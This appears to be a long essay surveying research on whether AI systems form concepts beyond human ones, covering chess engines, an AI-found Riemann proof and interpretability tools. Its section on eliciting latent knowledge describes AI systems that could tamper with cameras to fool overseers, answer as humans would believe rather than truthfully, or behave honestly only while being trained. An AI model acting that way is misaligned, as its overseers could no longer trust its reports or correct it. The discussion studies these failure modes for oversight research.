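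The models did much better when Chlapanis and colleagues asked them to rate words for qualities such as emotion, morality and colour. The best reached 0.76, against a human ceiling of about 0.87, and on this task larger models did score higher. So the models had much of the relevant information but didn't bring it up the way people do. The researchers also found features inside two smaller models that tracked some of these qualities. Strengthening a feature linked to social content made the model list more social properties.

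The low correlations suggest that a model that can rate the emotional side of a concept correctly may not draw on it unprompted. They don't show that models would classify just and unjust acts differently, because two judges could first think of quite different things when they hear "justice" and still agree on every case.

The models' answers were also more like one another's than like people's. So models can resemble each other without resembling us, which matters for the Platonic hypothesis. Chlapanis and colleagues think the models may resemble each other partly because their training data overlap. If so, the resemblance is weak evidence that any capable mind would reach these categories.

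The effect of later training is unclear. Chlapanis and colleagues found that models which had only learned to predict text were somewhat closer to people than models with further training. *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in LLMs* (2025) found instead that models trained to follow instructions matched people better on 213 emotion words, such as "dread" and "alienation". Both findings may be right, since the first study looked at what models list freely and the second at which words they treat as similar. Further training could make a model's similarity judgements more human while making its free associations less so.

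### Moral concepts

Studies of moral concepts often start from moral foundations theory, which holds that human moral judgement draws on a few inborn concerns. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) lists them as care, fairness, loyalty, authority, sanctity and, in later versions, liberty. According to the theory, care, fairness and liberty protect individuals, while the others bind people into groups.

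*Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models* (2026) used short stories about moral situations to find directions for different moral concerns in models' activations. The models separated the concerns much as human labels do, and this structure appeared while they were learning to predict text. To test whether the models use these directions, the researchers altered the activations along them and measured how the models' moral judgements changed.

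The study concludes that models encode moral concepts in a way that is "isomorphic to human judgment", meaning that the two have the same structure. That is a strong claim to base on directions found with human categories, because this method, like probing, can miss whatever those categories leave out. Stories written to illustrate one concern also tend to be clear cases. To find out whether a model shares our concept of consent, researchers would need harder cases, such as a patient who signs a form without being able to read it.

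Altering the activations changed what the models judged to be right or wrong. But the models may predict moral judgements without acting on them, like the anthropologist among believers in witches. Researchers could test this by giving a model a task in which harming someone would help it succeed, then altering the direction for care to see whether it acts differently.

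## What chess and mathematics show about concepts beyond ours

Games and mathematics offer another way to look for concepts that people lack. Machines can beat every human player at chess and Go, and they now solve mathematical problems that people had failed to solve for decades. Anyone can check who won a game or whether a proof is valid without knowing which concepts the machine used. If a machine succeeds where experts fail, researchers can ask whether it has a concept the experts lack, and whether the experts can learn it.

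AlphaGo's move 37, the standard example, is hard to interpret. It was a shoulder hit, which every Go player knows, but on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals rarely played one. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025) point out in *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero* that superhuman play can come from sheer computation, from new ways of reasoning with known ideas, or from knowledge people don't have. A single move could come from any of these. Stronger evidence of a new concept would be many positions in which the same idea works, and a person who learned the idea from some of them and then applied it to the others.

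Schut and colleagues followed that plan in their chess study of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned by playing against itself and never saw a human game. McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022), in *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, had already probed it for human chess concepts and found many strong correspondences. This supports the view that machines converge on our concepts, since AlphaZero could not have copied them from people. But McGrath and colleagues were looking for concepts that people already had.

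### Finding a concept without a name for it

AlphaZero combines a neural network with a search. The network estimates how good a position is and which moves look promising, and the search uses those estimates to explore lines of play and choose one. If the chosen line reflects an idea, some pattern in the network's activations should be stronger along that line than along a rejected one.

Let z⁺ₜ be the activations in one layer t moves into the preferred line, and z⁻ₜ the activations at the same point in a rejected line. Schut and colleagues look for the list of weights v that minimises

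‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ₜ ≥ v·z⁻ₜ for every t

The quantity ‖v‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the weights. Keeping it small pushes most of them to zero, so the concept depends on few numbers. In practice the inequality needs some margin, since a list of zeros would otherwise satisfy it. The problem is convex, so a computer can find the best solution without getting stuck on a worse one. If a plan is meant to avoid something, the inequality is reversed. Rejected lines that branch off at several different moves add further conditions, which makes v less likely to mix several ideas.

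The method needs no human labelling. To favour advanced ideas, the researchers used positions where two versions of AlphaZero disagreed about the best move. The versions were 75 rating points apart, so the stronger one would score about 61 per cent against the weaker.

This produces many vectors. Some stand for familiar concepts or fit only one position, so Schut and colleagues applied two filters.

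One filter tests whether another network can learn the concept. For each vector, the researchers found more positions, which they call prototypes, that satisfy the same inequalities. As the student, they used an earlier version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the finished version in fewer than 20 per cent of these positions. They trained the student to imitate the finished version on some of the prototypes and tested it on the rest. Students trained on prototypes improved much more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. Fifty passes through a small set of prototypes could improve a student as much as 10,000 to 250,000 rounds of ordinary training. This filter removed 97.6 per cent of the vectors.

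The other filter tests for novelty. The researchers fed positions from grandmasters' games and from AlphaZero's own games through AlphaZero's network. In one late layer, the activations from the human games spanned 7,857 independent directions and those from AlphaZero's games spanned 8,269. For each concept vector v, the researchers took k directions from each set and compared how well they could rebuild v:

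novelty = (error using human directions) − (error using AlphaZero's directions)

They kept a concept only if this was positive for every k they tried, which removed another 27.1 per cent. Fewer than 2 vectors in 100 survived both filters.

The novelty filter measures what happens in games, but grandmasters might understand an idea and avoid it because it is too risky with little time on the clock. So it matters how they did when they faced the positions themselves.

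### Four grandmasters

Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, took part. Each received puzzles for three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept and no hint of what the concepts were. They first tried to find the best continuation on their own, then studied the same puzzles with AlphaZero's solutions, and finally tried new puzzles for the same concepts. An answer counted as correct if it matched AlphaZero's.

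| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved after studying |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |

Their combined score rose from 13 of 52 (25 per cent) to 24 of 51 (47 per cent). Scores rose on eight of the 13 concepts, stayed the same on three and fell on two.

Schut and colleagues report an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept with a standard error of 0.12, which would put the gain seven standard errors above zero. That standard error looks too small. Puzzle scores are whole numbers, and the 13 changes in score were eight rises, three ties and two falls. With an average of 0.85, such changes must have a standard error of at least about 0.32, so the gain is at most 2.7 standard errors above zero. This is still evidence of improvement, but much weaker than the reported standard error implies.

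It is less clear whether the players learned the particular concepts or just that the odd-looking move in this study tends to be right. Schut and colleagues raise the second possibility but think it less likely because grandmasters look for unobvious moves all the time. A second group of grandmasters who studied AlphaZero's solutions to unrelated positions would have helped settle the question, but the study made that kind of comparison only for the student networks. It would be easy to recruit weaker players for a larger study, but they might be unable to learn ideas that a world champion can.

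The study makes it plausible that people can learn some machine concepts that researchers found without using human labels. We can't infer from it what share of AlphaZero's concepts people could learn, because the filters removed any concept that a student network failed to learn from examples. Many of the discarded vectors were probably noise, but the filters would probably have removed any alien concepts too. The results therefore only modestly support explanatory optimism, Ayonrinde and Jaburi's conjecture that few or no important concepts are alien.

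### Old ideas in new combinations

In one puzzle, a grandmaster develops a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first uses the bishop to attack a knight, which provokes Black into pushing a pawn to drive the bishop away, and then moves it to the same square. A few moves later, White gives up the queen, conventionally worth nine points, for a knight and a bishop, together worth six. White stands better after the sacrifice because the pawn push has exposed Black's king, but the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn were still on its starting square.

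In another, White's strongest pieces are lined up against a weakened king. Most players would keep attacking, but AlphaZero pulls the queen back and regroups on the other side of the board. This slow-looking plan is the only one that keeps White's advantage.

Schut and colleagues conclude that the concepts they found in AlphaZero often go against traditional chess principles in how they combine ideas players have long known, such as provoking a weakness, sacrificing a queen or switching from one side of the board to the other. They suggest that people learn early which ideas belong in which positions, while AlphaZero learned those links on its own and gives less weight to the value of pieces. AlphaZero also learned to find the best move, whereas people play to beat opponents who get tired and run short of time. If that explanation is right, AlphaZero's concepts differ from ours partly because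 it plays for a different purpose, as the critics of convergence would expect.

A combination of old ideas can still be a new concept. Checkmate combines an attack on the king with the lack of any escape. A player who knows only those two ideas does not yet have the concept of checkmate, though knowing them makes it easier to learn.

Even so, nobody has a good definition of these concepts. Schut and colleagues describe the one behind the queen's retreat as "roughly dynamic piece maneuvers that span the chess board", and admit that it isn't obvious what the two puzzles they print for another concept have in common. Their graph of how concepts relate links that second concept to the human-labeled concepts of controlling space and recapturing pieces. A grandmaster still went from solving 0 of 4 of that concept's puzzles to solving 2 of 4. Teaching by example let the researchers avoid coining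 new words, but it also makes it hard to tell whether the grandmaster's new concept covers the same positions as AlphaZero's.

### When a probe stops working

Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, reached a more dramatic conclusion about a different program, a transformer with 270 million parameters. Transformers are the kind of network behind most language models. This one takes a position as a line of text, chooses a move without search, and plays standard chess at grandmaster level.

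Lomasov and colleagues probed four of the model's 18 layers for six human concepts, including control of the centre and the knight outpost, a protected square from which enemy pawns can't chase a knight away. Their best probes were about 80 to 85 per cent accurate in the early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent accurate by layer 15. They take this to mean that the early layers represent chess much as humans do, while the later layers represent it in ways alien to us.

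That doesn't follow, because a late layer may still hold the information in a form that the probe can't read. Lomasov and colleagues also tried a more flexible probe that reads all the activations in a layer together, and it too failed in late layers. But this probe was worse overall. Its average accuracy for knight outposts on standard positions was 62 per cent, compared with 84 per cent for a simpler probe on the same task. Its failure in late layers is therefore weak evidence that the information is missing there.

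The model may also have used the concept and then discarded it. Suppose a program checks a position for six human concepts, including a knight outpost, each present half the time and independent of the others. It awards one point for each and passes only the total to its later layers. A total of 0 or 6 shows whether there is an outpost, but with a total of 3, an outpost is as likely as not. Averaged over all positions, the best guess from the total is right 42 times in 64, or about 66 per cent of the time. A probe of the program's later layers would therefore score about as badly as the ones in the study, even though the program uses only human concepts.

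High probe accuracy in the early layers is also ambiguous. Those layers are close to the board description, which shows where the pieces are, so the probe may be doing some of the classification itself. Researchers could check this by fitting the same probe directly to the board description and measuring how much accuracy the model's layers add.

In their preprint *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut and colleagues tested their method on human strategic concepts and could still read them in AlphaZero's late layers, with a score of about 0.9. This suggests that strong play needn't make human concepts unreadable, but it doesn't explain the transformer's results, because AlphaZero and the transformer differ in design and training.

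Lomasov and colleagues also collected 240 positions from Chess960, a variant that shuffles the pieces' starting squares so that memorised openings are useless. Experts chose 40 positions to illustrate each concept. Probes trained on standard chess did worse on these positions, by 1 to 12 percentage points depending on the concept and the probe. The knight-outpost probe, for example, fell from 84 to 72 per cent. The paper's abstract gives a drop of 10 to 20 per cent, which is larger than most of the drops reported in the paper itself.

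They infer that the model relies on memorised patterns. This is a reasonable guess, because the model plays Chess960 at closer to amateur level. But the probe may rely on them instead, if it learned to detect things that usually accompany an outpost in standard games. And because the model plays Chess960 badly, its concepts in that game are a poor example of concepts beyond ours.

To show that the late layers contain a foreign concept, researchers would have to find a pattern there that affects the model's moves and show that no human concept matches it. Failing to find six human concepts in those layers is a reason to look for such a pattern, but it doesn't show that one exists.

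### Seventeen million lines

A much larger example came from mathematics on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's AI model Claude. The hypothesis, proposed in 1859, says that certain zeros of a function closely tied to the prime numbers all lie on one line. Alpöge released the proof as 175,187 files of code for the proof checker Lean, about 17 million lines.

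The next day the Lean and Mathlib communities, in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), certified that the proof was correct. They confirmed that it proves the standard statement of the hypothesis, which was already in Mathlib, Lean's shared library. Several independently written programs accepted every step, and two of them come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof.

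Alpöge released no paper explaining the argument. A written version runs to about 60,000 pages, according to Landymore (2026), in *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*; Alpöge first said it was over 250,000, then called that figure a joke. McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard: "At the minute, we don't even know why the theorem is true." Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, suggests that the proof may be mathematics' move 37.

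### Whether a proof has to explain

De Toffoli and Duede, in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph*, argue that the flood of machine-written proofs is a reason for mathematicians to choose an ideal that requires proofs to be intelligible and shareable. For most of history, anyone who proved a new theorem had to grasp the ideas that made it true, and could pass them on. Readers could in principle go through such a proof themselves, so they had a reason to believe the theorem without trusting anyone. The ideal De Toffoli and Duede propose would replace the formal proof, which is the ideal on the common view that ordinary proofs succeed because someone could turn them into formal ones.

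They are right that something is missing, but it isn't certainty. People who distrust one checking program can use another or write their own, and several did. Readable proofs can also be wrong. On the day of Alpöge's announcement, the mathematician Ravi Vakil posted a 940-page draft proof of a more general form of the hypothesis, which Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. Torres (2026) recounts in *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* that an expert had been reading the draft for months. About eight hours after posting it, Vakil added that several people had found problems in it using AI models.

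A proof can establish that a theorem is true without explaining why, and part of the dispute is over whether the word "proof" should cover establishing the truth, explaining it, or both. McBurnett reports that the mathematician Terence Tao wants his colleagues to give less credit for being first to a proof and more for what he calls digestion, which means explaining a result until it has "its right proof rather than its first proof".

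A readable account helps only if it describes the same argument. Torres summarises a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen on OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. OpenAI had published a written proof together with a formal proof in Lean. The paper shows that the two don't correspond, so someone who studied the written proof to learn how the formal one works would have learned a different argument.

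### Length and foreignness

A proof can be hard to understand because it is long or because it uses ideas nobody has seen before. These are separate problems. Multiplying two 3,000-digit numbers by hand would fill thousands of pages but require only school arithmetic. A one-page proof could be too hard for any reader to follow if every line used an unfamiliar definition.

Most of the Riemann proof's length came from building the tools its final argument needed, not from foreign ideas. The final argument took up just 6.6 per cent of the code, and many of the tools were well-established mathematics that nobody had yet added to Lean's library. Jay (2026), in *刚刚，黎曼猜想证明代码暴砍了99.5%！只剩7.6万行*, reports that programmers who tried to trim the proof by deleting unused code could remove only about 8 per cent. On 25 November Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, working with Claude, posted a rewritten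 proof of about 76,000 lines, along with a more readable edition of about 300,000. Jay estimates very roughly that the short version corresponds to fewer than 1,300 pages.

Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, suggests measuring how comprehensible a proof is by its size relative to a shared library of definitions and theorems. Items already in the library don't count toward that size. A machine can make a proof far longer than necessary by repeating a pattern instead of defining it once. For example, a 50-line definition that saves 20 lines per use shortens the proof by 19,950 lines if it is used 1,000 times.

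This also suggests how a machine's mathematical concepts might differ from ours. Letovsky notes that accidents of history shaped the human library and that nobody designed it to be as compact as possible. A machine that searched for the most compact library might choose definitions people never thought of. Like the notebooks in Eisenstat's theory of condensation, these definitions would be useful to anyone with the same questions, so people would have good reason to learn them.

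So far there is little sign that the Riemann proof needed concepts of this kind. *The architecture of the announced proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (2026) divides the argument into three stages. The hard part establishes an upper bound on certain sums over prime numbers, on stretches arbitrarily far along the number line. Analysis then shows that a zero on one side of the critical line would break this bound, and a known symmetry rules out zeros on the other side. The tools for the hard part, such as theta lifts and Galois representations, are advanced but familiar to specialists.

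In *An Atlas of the Riemann Proof*, Zador mapped five Lean proofs onto 35 fields of mathematics. The Riemann proof was spread over the equivalent of 12 fields, more than any of the others, and 29 per cent of the links between its steps joined different fields. According to Zador, mathematicians have so far found no fundamentally new mathematics in it. This map is crude, since Zador isn't a mathematician and a program assigned the steps to fields using the names of files and results. But it fits the pattern in AlphaZero's chess, which combined known ideas in surprising ways.

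People do not yet understand the whole argument. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, links to a 265-page guide, written with three AI models, that reduces the hypothesis to 13 simpler statements but proves none of them outright. Claude helped write the shorter Lean proof, so its brevity doesn't show that any person has followed it.

Other machine-made proofs from the same autumn have been easier to understand. One concerns 3SUM, the problem of finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero. Computer scientists had long assumed that the time needed to solve it must grow essentially with the square of the list's length. An internal Anthropic model lowered the exponent from 2 to 1.9992, and Josh Alman and Virginia Vassilevska Williams then simplified and strengthened the proof in *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (2026). Another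 proof settled the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, about how much faster quantum computers can be on certain problems. Scott Aaronson, one of the two people it is named after, reported in November 2026 that human experts had gone through the proof and understood it. In both cases, experts could follow a machine's argument to a result they had not been able to reach themselves, but these may be the easier cases, so they don't tell us what to expect from the Riemann proof.

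### What would show that a proof needs a new concept

Every definition in a Lean proof is built from simpler ones, down to terms that people wrote. A formal proof therefore can't contain a concept that is untranslatable in Davidson's sense. It could still contain a concept whose definition is so long or intricate that nobody could learn to use it, which would make the concept alien in Ayonrinde and Jaburi's sense.

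A proof also rarely has to use a particular concept. In 1824 Niels Henrik Abel proved that no formula built from arithmetic and roots can solve every equation of the fifth degree. He did it without what we now call groups, which Évariste Galois introduced a few years later. Groups give a clearer proof and also explain which equations can be solved with arithmetic and roots.

A practical test would therefore start with a definition in the machine's proof that matches nothing in the literature. Mathematicians could replace each use of the definition with its full meaning and see how much longer the proof becomes. If the proof grows enormously, the definition is useful, and they could then look for a proof about as short as the machine's original that uses only familiar concepts. Finding one would show that the new concept was dispensable. If they found none, that would be some evidence that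 the concept was needed, but not conclusive evidence, because it is usually very hard to show that no short proof exists.

People could test whether such a concept was alien or only unfamiliar by trying to learn it. As in the grandmasters' test, specialists could study some theorems that the concept helps to prove, then try to use it on others. If they succeeded, the concept would have been only unfamiliar. If many able people failed after years of good teaching, the case for calling it alien would be much stronger than any that chess or mathematics has produced so far.

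Even an ordinary proof could come from a search guided by concepts no human has. At each step Claude had to pick promising routes from a vast number of useless ones, and the Lean files don't record how it chose. Alpöge steered months of attempts, so some of that judgement was human. To learn about the rest, researchers would have to examine the model's activations during the search, as Schut and colleagues did with AlphaZero. The shoulder hit in Go raises the same problem, because AlphaGo may have chosen a familiar move for an unfamiliar reason.

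## Why a translation of a machine's aims is hard to check

If researchers looked inside a machine and described its aims in plain English, their description might be right, or it might only fit the cases they had tried. Wentworth and Lorell's theorem can guarantee that some function translates the machine's variables into ours, but many other functions may give the same answers in every familiar case, and the theorem doesn't provide a way to identify the right one.

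### The vault and the camera

In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) imagine a vault full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. The owner can watch the room through a camera but can't operate the machinery, so an AI system does. The system relies on a *predictor*, a network trained to predict what the camera will show after a given sequence of actions. The system searches many sequences and carries out one whose predicted video looks good to people.

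Some of these sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow. One might stop a thief, while another might let the thief take the diamond and leave a picture of it in front of the lens. Both produce the same video, so the search does not favour the one that keeps the diamond safe. Extra cameras would help for a while, but a good enough search could find plans that fake their video too. The predictor must still somehow represent the difference between the two sequences, since it could hardly predict what a blocked camera will show without modelling whatever blocks it. *Eliciting latent knowledge*, or ELK, is the problem of training a system to report such facts.

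The obvious approach is to add a *reporter*, a second part of the network that reads the predictor's activations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" People train it on scenes simple enough that they can be sure what happened, and hope it will keep answering truthfully in scenes they can't judge.

At least two very different reporters would do perfectly in this training. The *direct translator* looks up what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into human terms. The *human simulator* uses only the actions and the predicted video, and works out what a person who saw them would believe. In symbols,

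translator's answer = f(z)

simulator's answer = H(v, a)

Here z stands for the values of all the variables in the predictor's model, v for the video and a for the actions. The function f converts the predictor's variables into human ones, and H is how people draw conclusions from what they see. In the training scenes people draw the right conclusion, so the translator and the simulator always give the same answer. If a thief takes the diamond and leaves a convincing picture of it behind, the translator answers "no" when asked whether the diamond is still there, and the simulator answers "yes".

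Mistaken labels favour the simulator, much as raters' mistakes favour a concept of what raters approve of. If people label 10,000 scenes and get 20 wrong, the translator's answers will differ from 20 of the labels, while the simulator's will match them all. If every label were correct, the two would fit the labels equally well.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi call an explanation of a network *behaviourally faithful* if it gives the same outputs as the network, and *explanatorily faithful* if its intermediate steps also match the network's. A description of a machine's aims could predict every choice the machine has made so far and still be wrong about what produced them. To check the intermediate steps, researchers would have to know which of the machine's variables correspond to which human concepts.

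### Why nobody can simply write the translator down

Sometimes a machine's concepts are easy to match to human ones. People might think of the diamond's location as "in the vault", "in a robber's pack" or "out of the country", while the predictor has a variable for each point in space that records what is there. A programmer could write the translator in a few lines, because it only has to search the points for the diamond and check which human category that location belongs to.

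Translation would be harder if the predictor modelled only atoms, because someone would have to specify which arrangements of atoms count as the diamond. Christiano and colleagues find such examples useful but don't expect mismatches to be so simple. They worry more about a predictor whose variables people wouldn't recognise as abstractions at all. In that case nobody could write down f, or tell by inspecting a proposed f whether it was correct.

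The simulator is much easier to specify than the wanted reporter. It needs the video, which people can already read because it is the predictor's output, and a model of how people think, which is the same for any predictor. People can therefore describe the simulator without knowing anything about the machine's ontology, but they would need to know something about that ontology to describe the wanted reporter.

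### Two remedies and a counterexample to each

Christiano and colleagues test ideas with a game in which a builder proposes a training method and a breaker tries to describe a possible world where it fails. That world has to be coherent but needn't be likely.

One proposal is to give people a better model of the world. If they understood everything the predictor does, they could correctly label the scenes that now fool them, and a reporter that imitated their old model would lose points. Ordinary science might be too slow, even with honest AI assistants, because training can produce a good predictor long before anyone can explain it. A method called *imitative generalisation* would instead have a computer search for the change to people's model that most improved their predictions. People would then use the improved model to label the scenes.

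The breaker replies that the best predictive model may contain no variable for "diamond" or "robber". People who adopted it could predict the video very well and still not know which of its variables to check to learn about the diamond. Christiano and colleagues compare this to receiving the code of our universe from aliens who are simulating it. We could run the code, watch ourselves walk around in the resulting video, and perhaps match parts of the code to everyday things in a way that seemed obviously right. The researchers think this might well happen, but they want an account of how people would know the match was correct, and they don't have one.

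Another proposal leaves people's model alone and penalises complicated reporters. Training would minimise

errors on the labelled scenes + λ × complexity of the reporter

where λ sets the size of the penalty. If both reporters make no errors, the simpler one wins. One might expect that to be the translator, since it needs only a dictionary between two sets of variables, whereas the simulator has to contain a whole model of how people reason.

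The dictionary gets longer as the predictor gets more complex. As an invented example, suppose the simulator has a complexity of 1,000 units, while the translator for a small predictor that models solid objects might need only 200. If each step down, from objects to molecules, then to atoms, then to fields, adds 300, the translator reaches 1,100 and the complexity penalty favours the simulator. The physical world doesn't have endless layers, but today's networks are complicated enough that a translation could be very long, which Wentworth thinks Yudkowsky expects.

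Christiano and colleagues had more hope for some other penalties. For example, one could compare the reporter's answers about two nearly identical scenes with tampering that people can see in only one of them. A reporter that mentions tampering only where people can see it is probably simulating them. A simulator could learn to keep its answers consistent, but that might take more computation than answering truthfully. Christiano and colleagues couldn't show that it would, or rule it out.

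The breaker's counterexamples show only that a method could fail. Training on easy questions might still produce the translator in practice, and Christiano and colleagues report that some people who are optimistic about AI expect it to. In 2021 Christiano gave about a 50 per cent chance that a solution for the worst case was possible, and a 25 per cent chance of major progress within a year.

### ELK in 2025 and 2026

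The problem is still open. A 2026 post on Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog lists it among tasks that are hard to supervise, unlike problems such as deception, which have public benchmarks.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) prove that no training method based only on feedback about behaviour can be certain to produce an honest agent, meaning one that says what it believes, even if all the feedback is correct. They consider an AI that answers questions about the weather from a station's measurements. The developers can check its answers about temperature, rain and wind, but they have no record of sunshine, so the training score can't depend directly on whether the sun shone. An agent can get full marks either by saying what it believes about sunshine or by saying whatever the evaluators would accept.

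In their set-up, every variable has a unique name and each question picks out a variable by its name, so the agent never has to work out what "sunshine" refers to. The theorem therefore holds even when the two sides share an ontology, and a mismatch would be a further difficulty. But the theorem is about certainty, so honest agents might still be the usual result. It also doesn't cover methods that look inside the network.

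*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) trains a language model under evaluators of varying quality and tells the model how good each evaluator is, in the hope that it will later answer as if for an ideal one. The paper cites earlier findings that language models can often estimate whether their own answers are correct, and that researchers can find directions in a model's activations that track truth, without using labels to find them. So the model may well already have the knowledge this training is meant to elicit. But nobody can supply examples from an ideal evaluator, and the model might learn to answer as if for a very careful human instead of learning to tell the truth.

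*Returning to ARC*, by ARC's new executive director, Paul Christiano (2026), describes a plan to find mechanistic explanations of how networks behave and use them to detect misaligned models. A copy of ARC's own page on Longterm Wiki presents such explanations as the most promising approach to the agenda of the 2021 report. If researchers knew why a model answers truthfully in training, they could predict when it would stop. For instance, it might tell the truth only when it believes it is being trained. Christiano gives ARC about a 10 per cent chance of reaching its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers' work obsolete.

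A LessWrong discussion of *Obstacles in ARC's agenda finding explanations* raises the serious objection that an explanation of limited size has to leave things out, and would naturally omit whatever makes no difference to the model's performance in training. That could include a hidden plan to misbehave later. Someone at ARC replied that the group had much clearer answers in 2026 than in 2025, though not necessarily more comforting ones.

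### What a label leaves out

Researchers face a smaller version of the same problem whenever they name a feature. In 2017, OpenAI reported finding a "sentiment neuron" in a language model. The evidence for the name was that the neuron's activation correlated reasonably well with sentiment on a standard set of labelled sentences. Other properties would correlate with those labels too, such as how many pleasant words a text contains.

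Suppose that in 950 of 1,000 customer messages, satisfied customers use pleasant words and dissatisfied customers use unpleasant ones. The other 50 come from dissatisfied customers who thank the company politely and never buy from it again. A feature that tracks pleasant words will match satisfaction 95 per cent of the time, and researchers may well label it "satisfied customer". If a machine acts to make this feature as strong as possible, they will conclude that its aim is to satisfy customers. But the machine could strengthen the feature just as much by getting dissatisfied customers to write politely.

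Hewitt and colleagues blame confirmation bias for part of this, because researchers hope to find human-like concepts in networks. They suggest writing *sentiment* with a subscript M, which removes a false impression but doesn't reveal where the feature and the human concept differ. To find out, someone has to think of the possibility that the feature tracks pleasant words instead, just as the observer had to think of offering the agent a brass button. They then have to collect messages that use pleasant words to express a negative sentiment, or the reverse.

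When a language model names the features, researchers score each description by how well it predicts which other texts will activate the feature. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) applied this procedure to networks with random parameters, and in many settings the scores were similar to those for trained networks. A random network has learned nothing, but its activations still depend on which words it receives, so some of its features will probably match recognisable kinds of text. A high score therefore shows that a description fits the texts, but not that the network learned the concept or uses it.

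In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov (2026) ran a similar check on the autoencoders themselves. When they fixed part of each autoencoder at random values, it still scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for a fully trained one. They also tested autoencoders on artificial data built from known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7 to 9 per cent of those features, although they accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation in the data.

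Some newer methods describe activations in whole sentences, which are easier to read but no easier to verify. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) note in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* that their training doesn't explicitly reward faithful descriptions. Steinhardt (2026) plans, in *Foundation Models for Oversight*, a model whose answers about another model people could justifiably trust, which is close to asking for the direct translator.

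### How the tool shapes what people find

The analyst's assumptions affect the translation before anyone writes a label. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that each sparse autoencoder design adds its own assumptions to those behind the general method. For example, a common design called TopK keeps only the few most active features for each input, so anyone who uses it assumes that weakly active features are seldom important. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana and colleagues, 2025) shows that every design suits concepts arranged in a particular way and may miss others entirely.

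Suppose a network represents colours as points on a circle. According to *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026), a tool that treats concepts as directions can capture such a shape with a group of directions that together span it, while a tool that treats concepts as points picks out landmarks along it. An analyst using the first tool might report two or three abstract dimensions of colour, while an analyst using the second might describe the same circle as red, yellow, green and blue.

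Even a single autoencoder design can give different results from one run to the next. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of autoencoders on the same model with the same data in the same order, changing only the random numbers they started from. They matched each feature in one autoencoder with a feature in the other, making the matched features as similar as possible overall. A feature counted as shared if its direction lay within about 46 degrees of its partner's, both where the autoencoder reads the activations and where it rebuilds them. That is close in a space with hundreds or thousands of dimensions, where two random directions are nearly always almost perpendicular.

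By this test, two autoencoders trained on the small language model Pythia 160M, with about 32,000 features each, shared 42 per cent of their features. Two trained on the larger Llama 3 8B, with 131,000 features each, shared 30 per cent. When Paulo and Belrose compared nine training runs on Pythia, about 35 per cent of features still appeared in only one run. Many of these looked meaningful. One responded to abbreviated country names in citations of United States Supreme Court cases, while its closest match in another run responded to fragments of longer words.

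Later work has made these differences look less arbitrary. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 autoencoders on GPT-2, an older language model. On average, a feature reappeared in about three quarters of the other runs, though the smaller autoencoders and looser matching rule may explain some of the difference from Paulo and Belrose's figures. Most features turned up in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing stable features damaged the model's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable ones. The unstable features mostly responded to things like punctuation and parts of words.

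The unstable features also spanned nearly the same region of the activation space in each run. Two surveyors could likewise map the same field using different axes, one measuring distances north and east and the other north-east and north-west. This is good evidence that unstable features are not pure noise. It also means there is no good reason to treat any single one of them as the machine's own concept.

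Peng, Kleinberg and Garg give the strongest reply in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (2026). They suppose that each list of activations is a sum of a few concept directions, drawn from a large fixed stock of "atoms". They prove that if the inputs are varied enough, this stock is essentially the only efficient one. Any smaller stock that describes everything exactly must sometimes use at least twice as many directions for a single input.

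Peng and colleagues imagine a person who sees a tree beside a pavement every day and coins one word for the pair. The word works well until the person wants to mention a tree standing alone, and then they need a second word meaning "without the pavement". Separate words for tree and pavement work better as situations become more varied. Peng and colleagues suggest that this helps explain why nearly all human languages have words for rivers, knees and drinking.

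The theory implies that a small autoencoder should find the most common atoms and that larger ones should keep them while adding rarer ones. Peng and colleagues tested this on two models that turn texts into lists of numbers. In autoencoders with about 4,000 features, about 70 per cent of the features had matches in all five larger sizes, the largest of which had 131,000 features. Autoencoders trained on different collections of text shared between 26 and 59 per cent of their features, compared with at most 15 per cent for an older statistical method.

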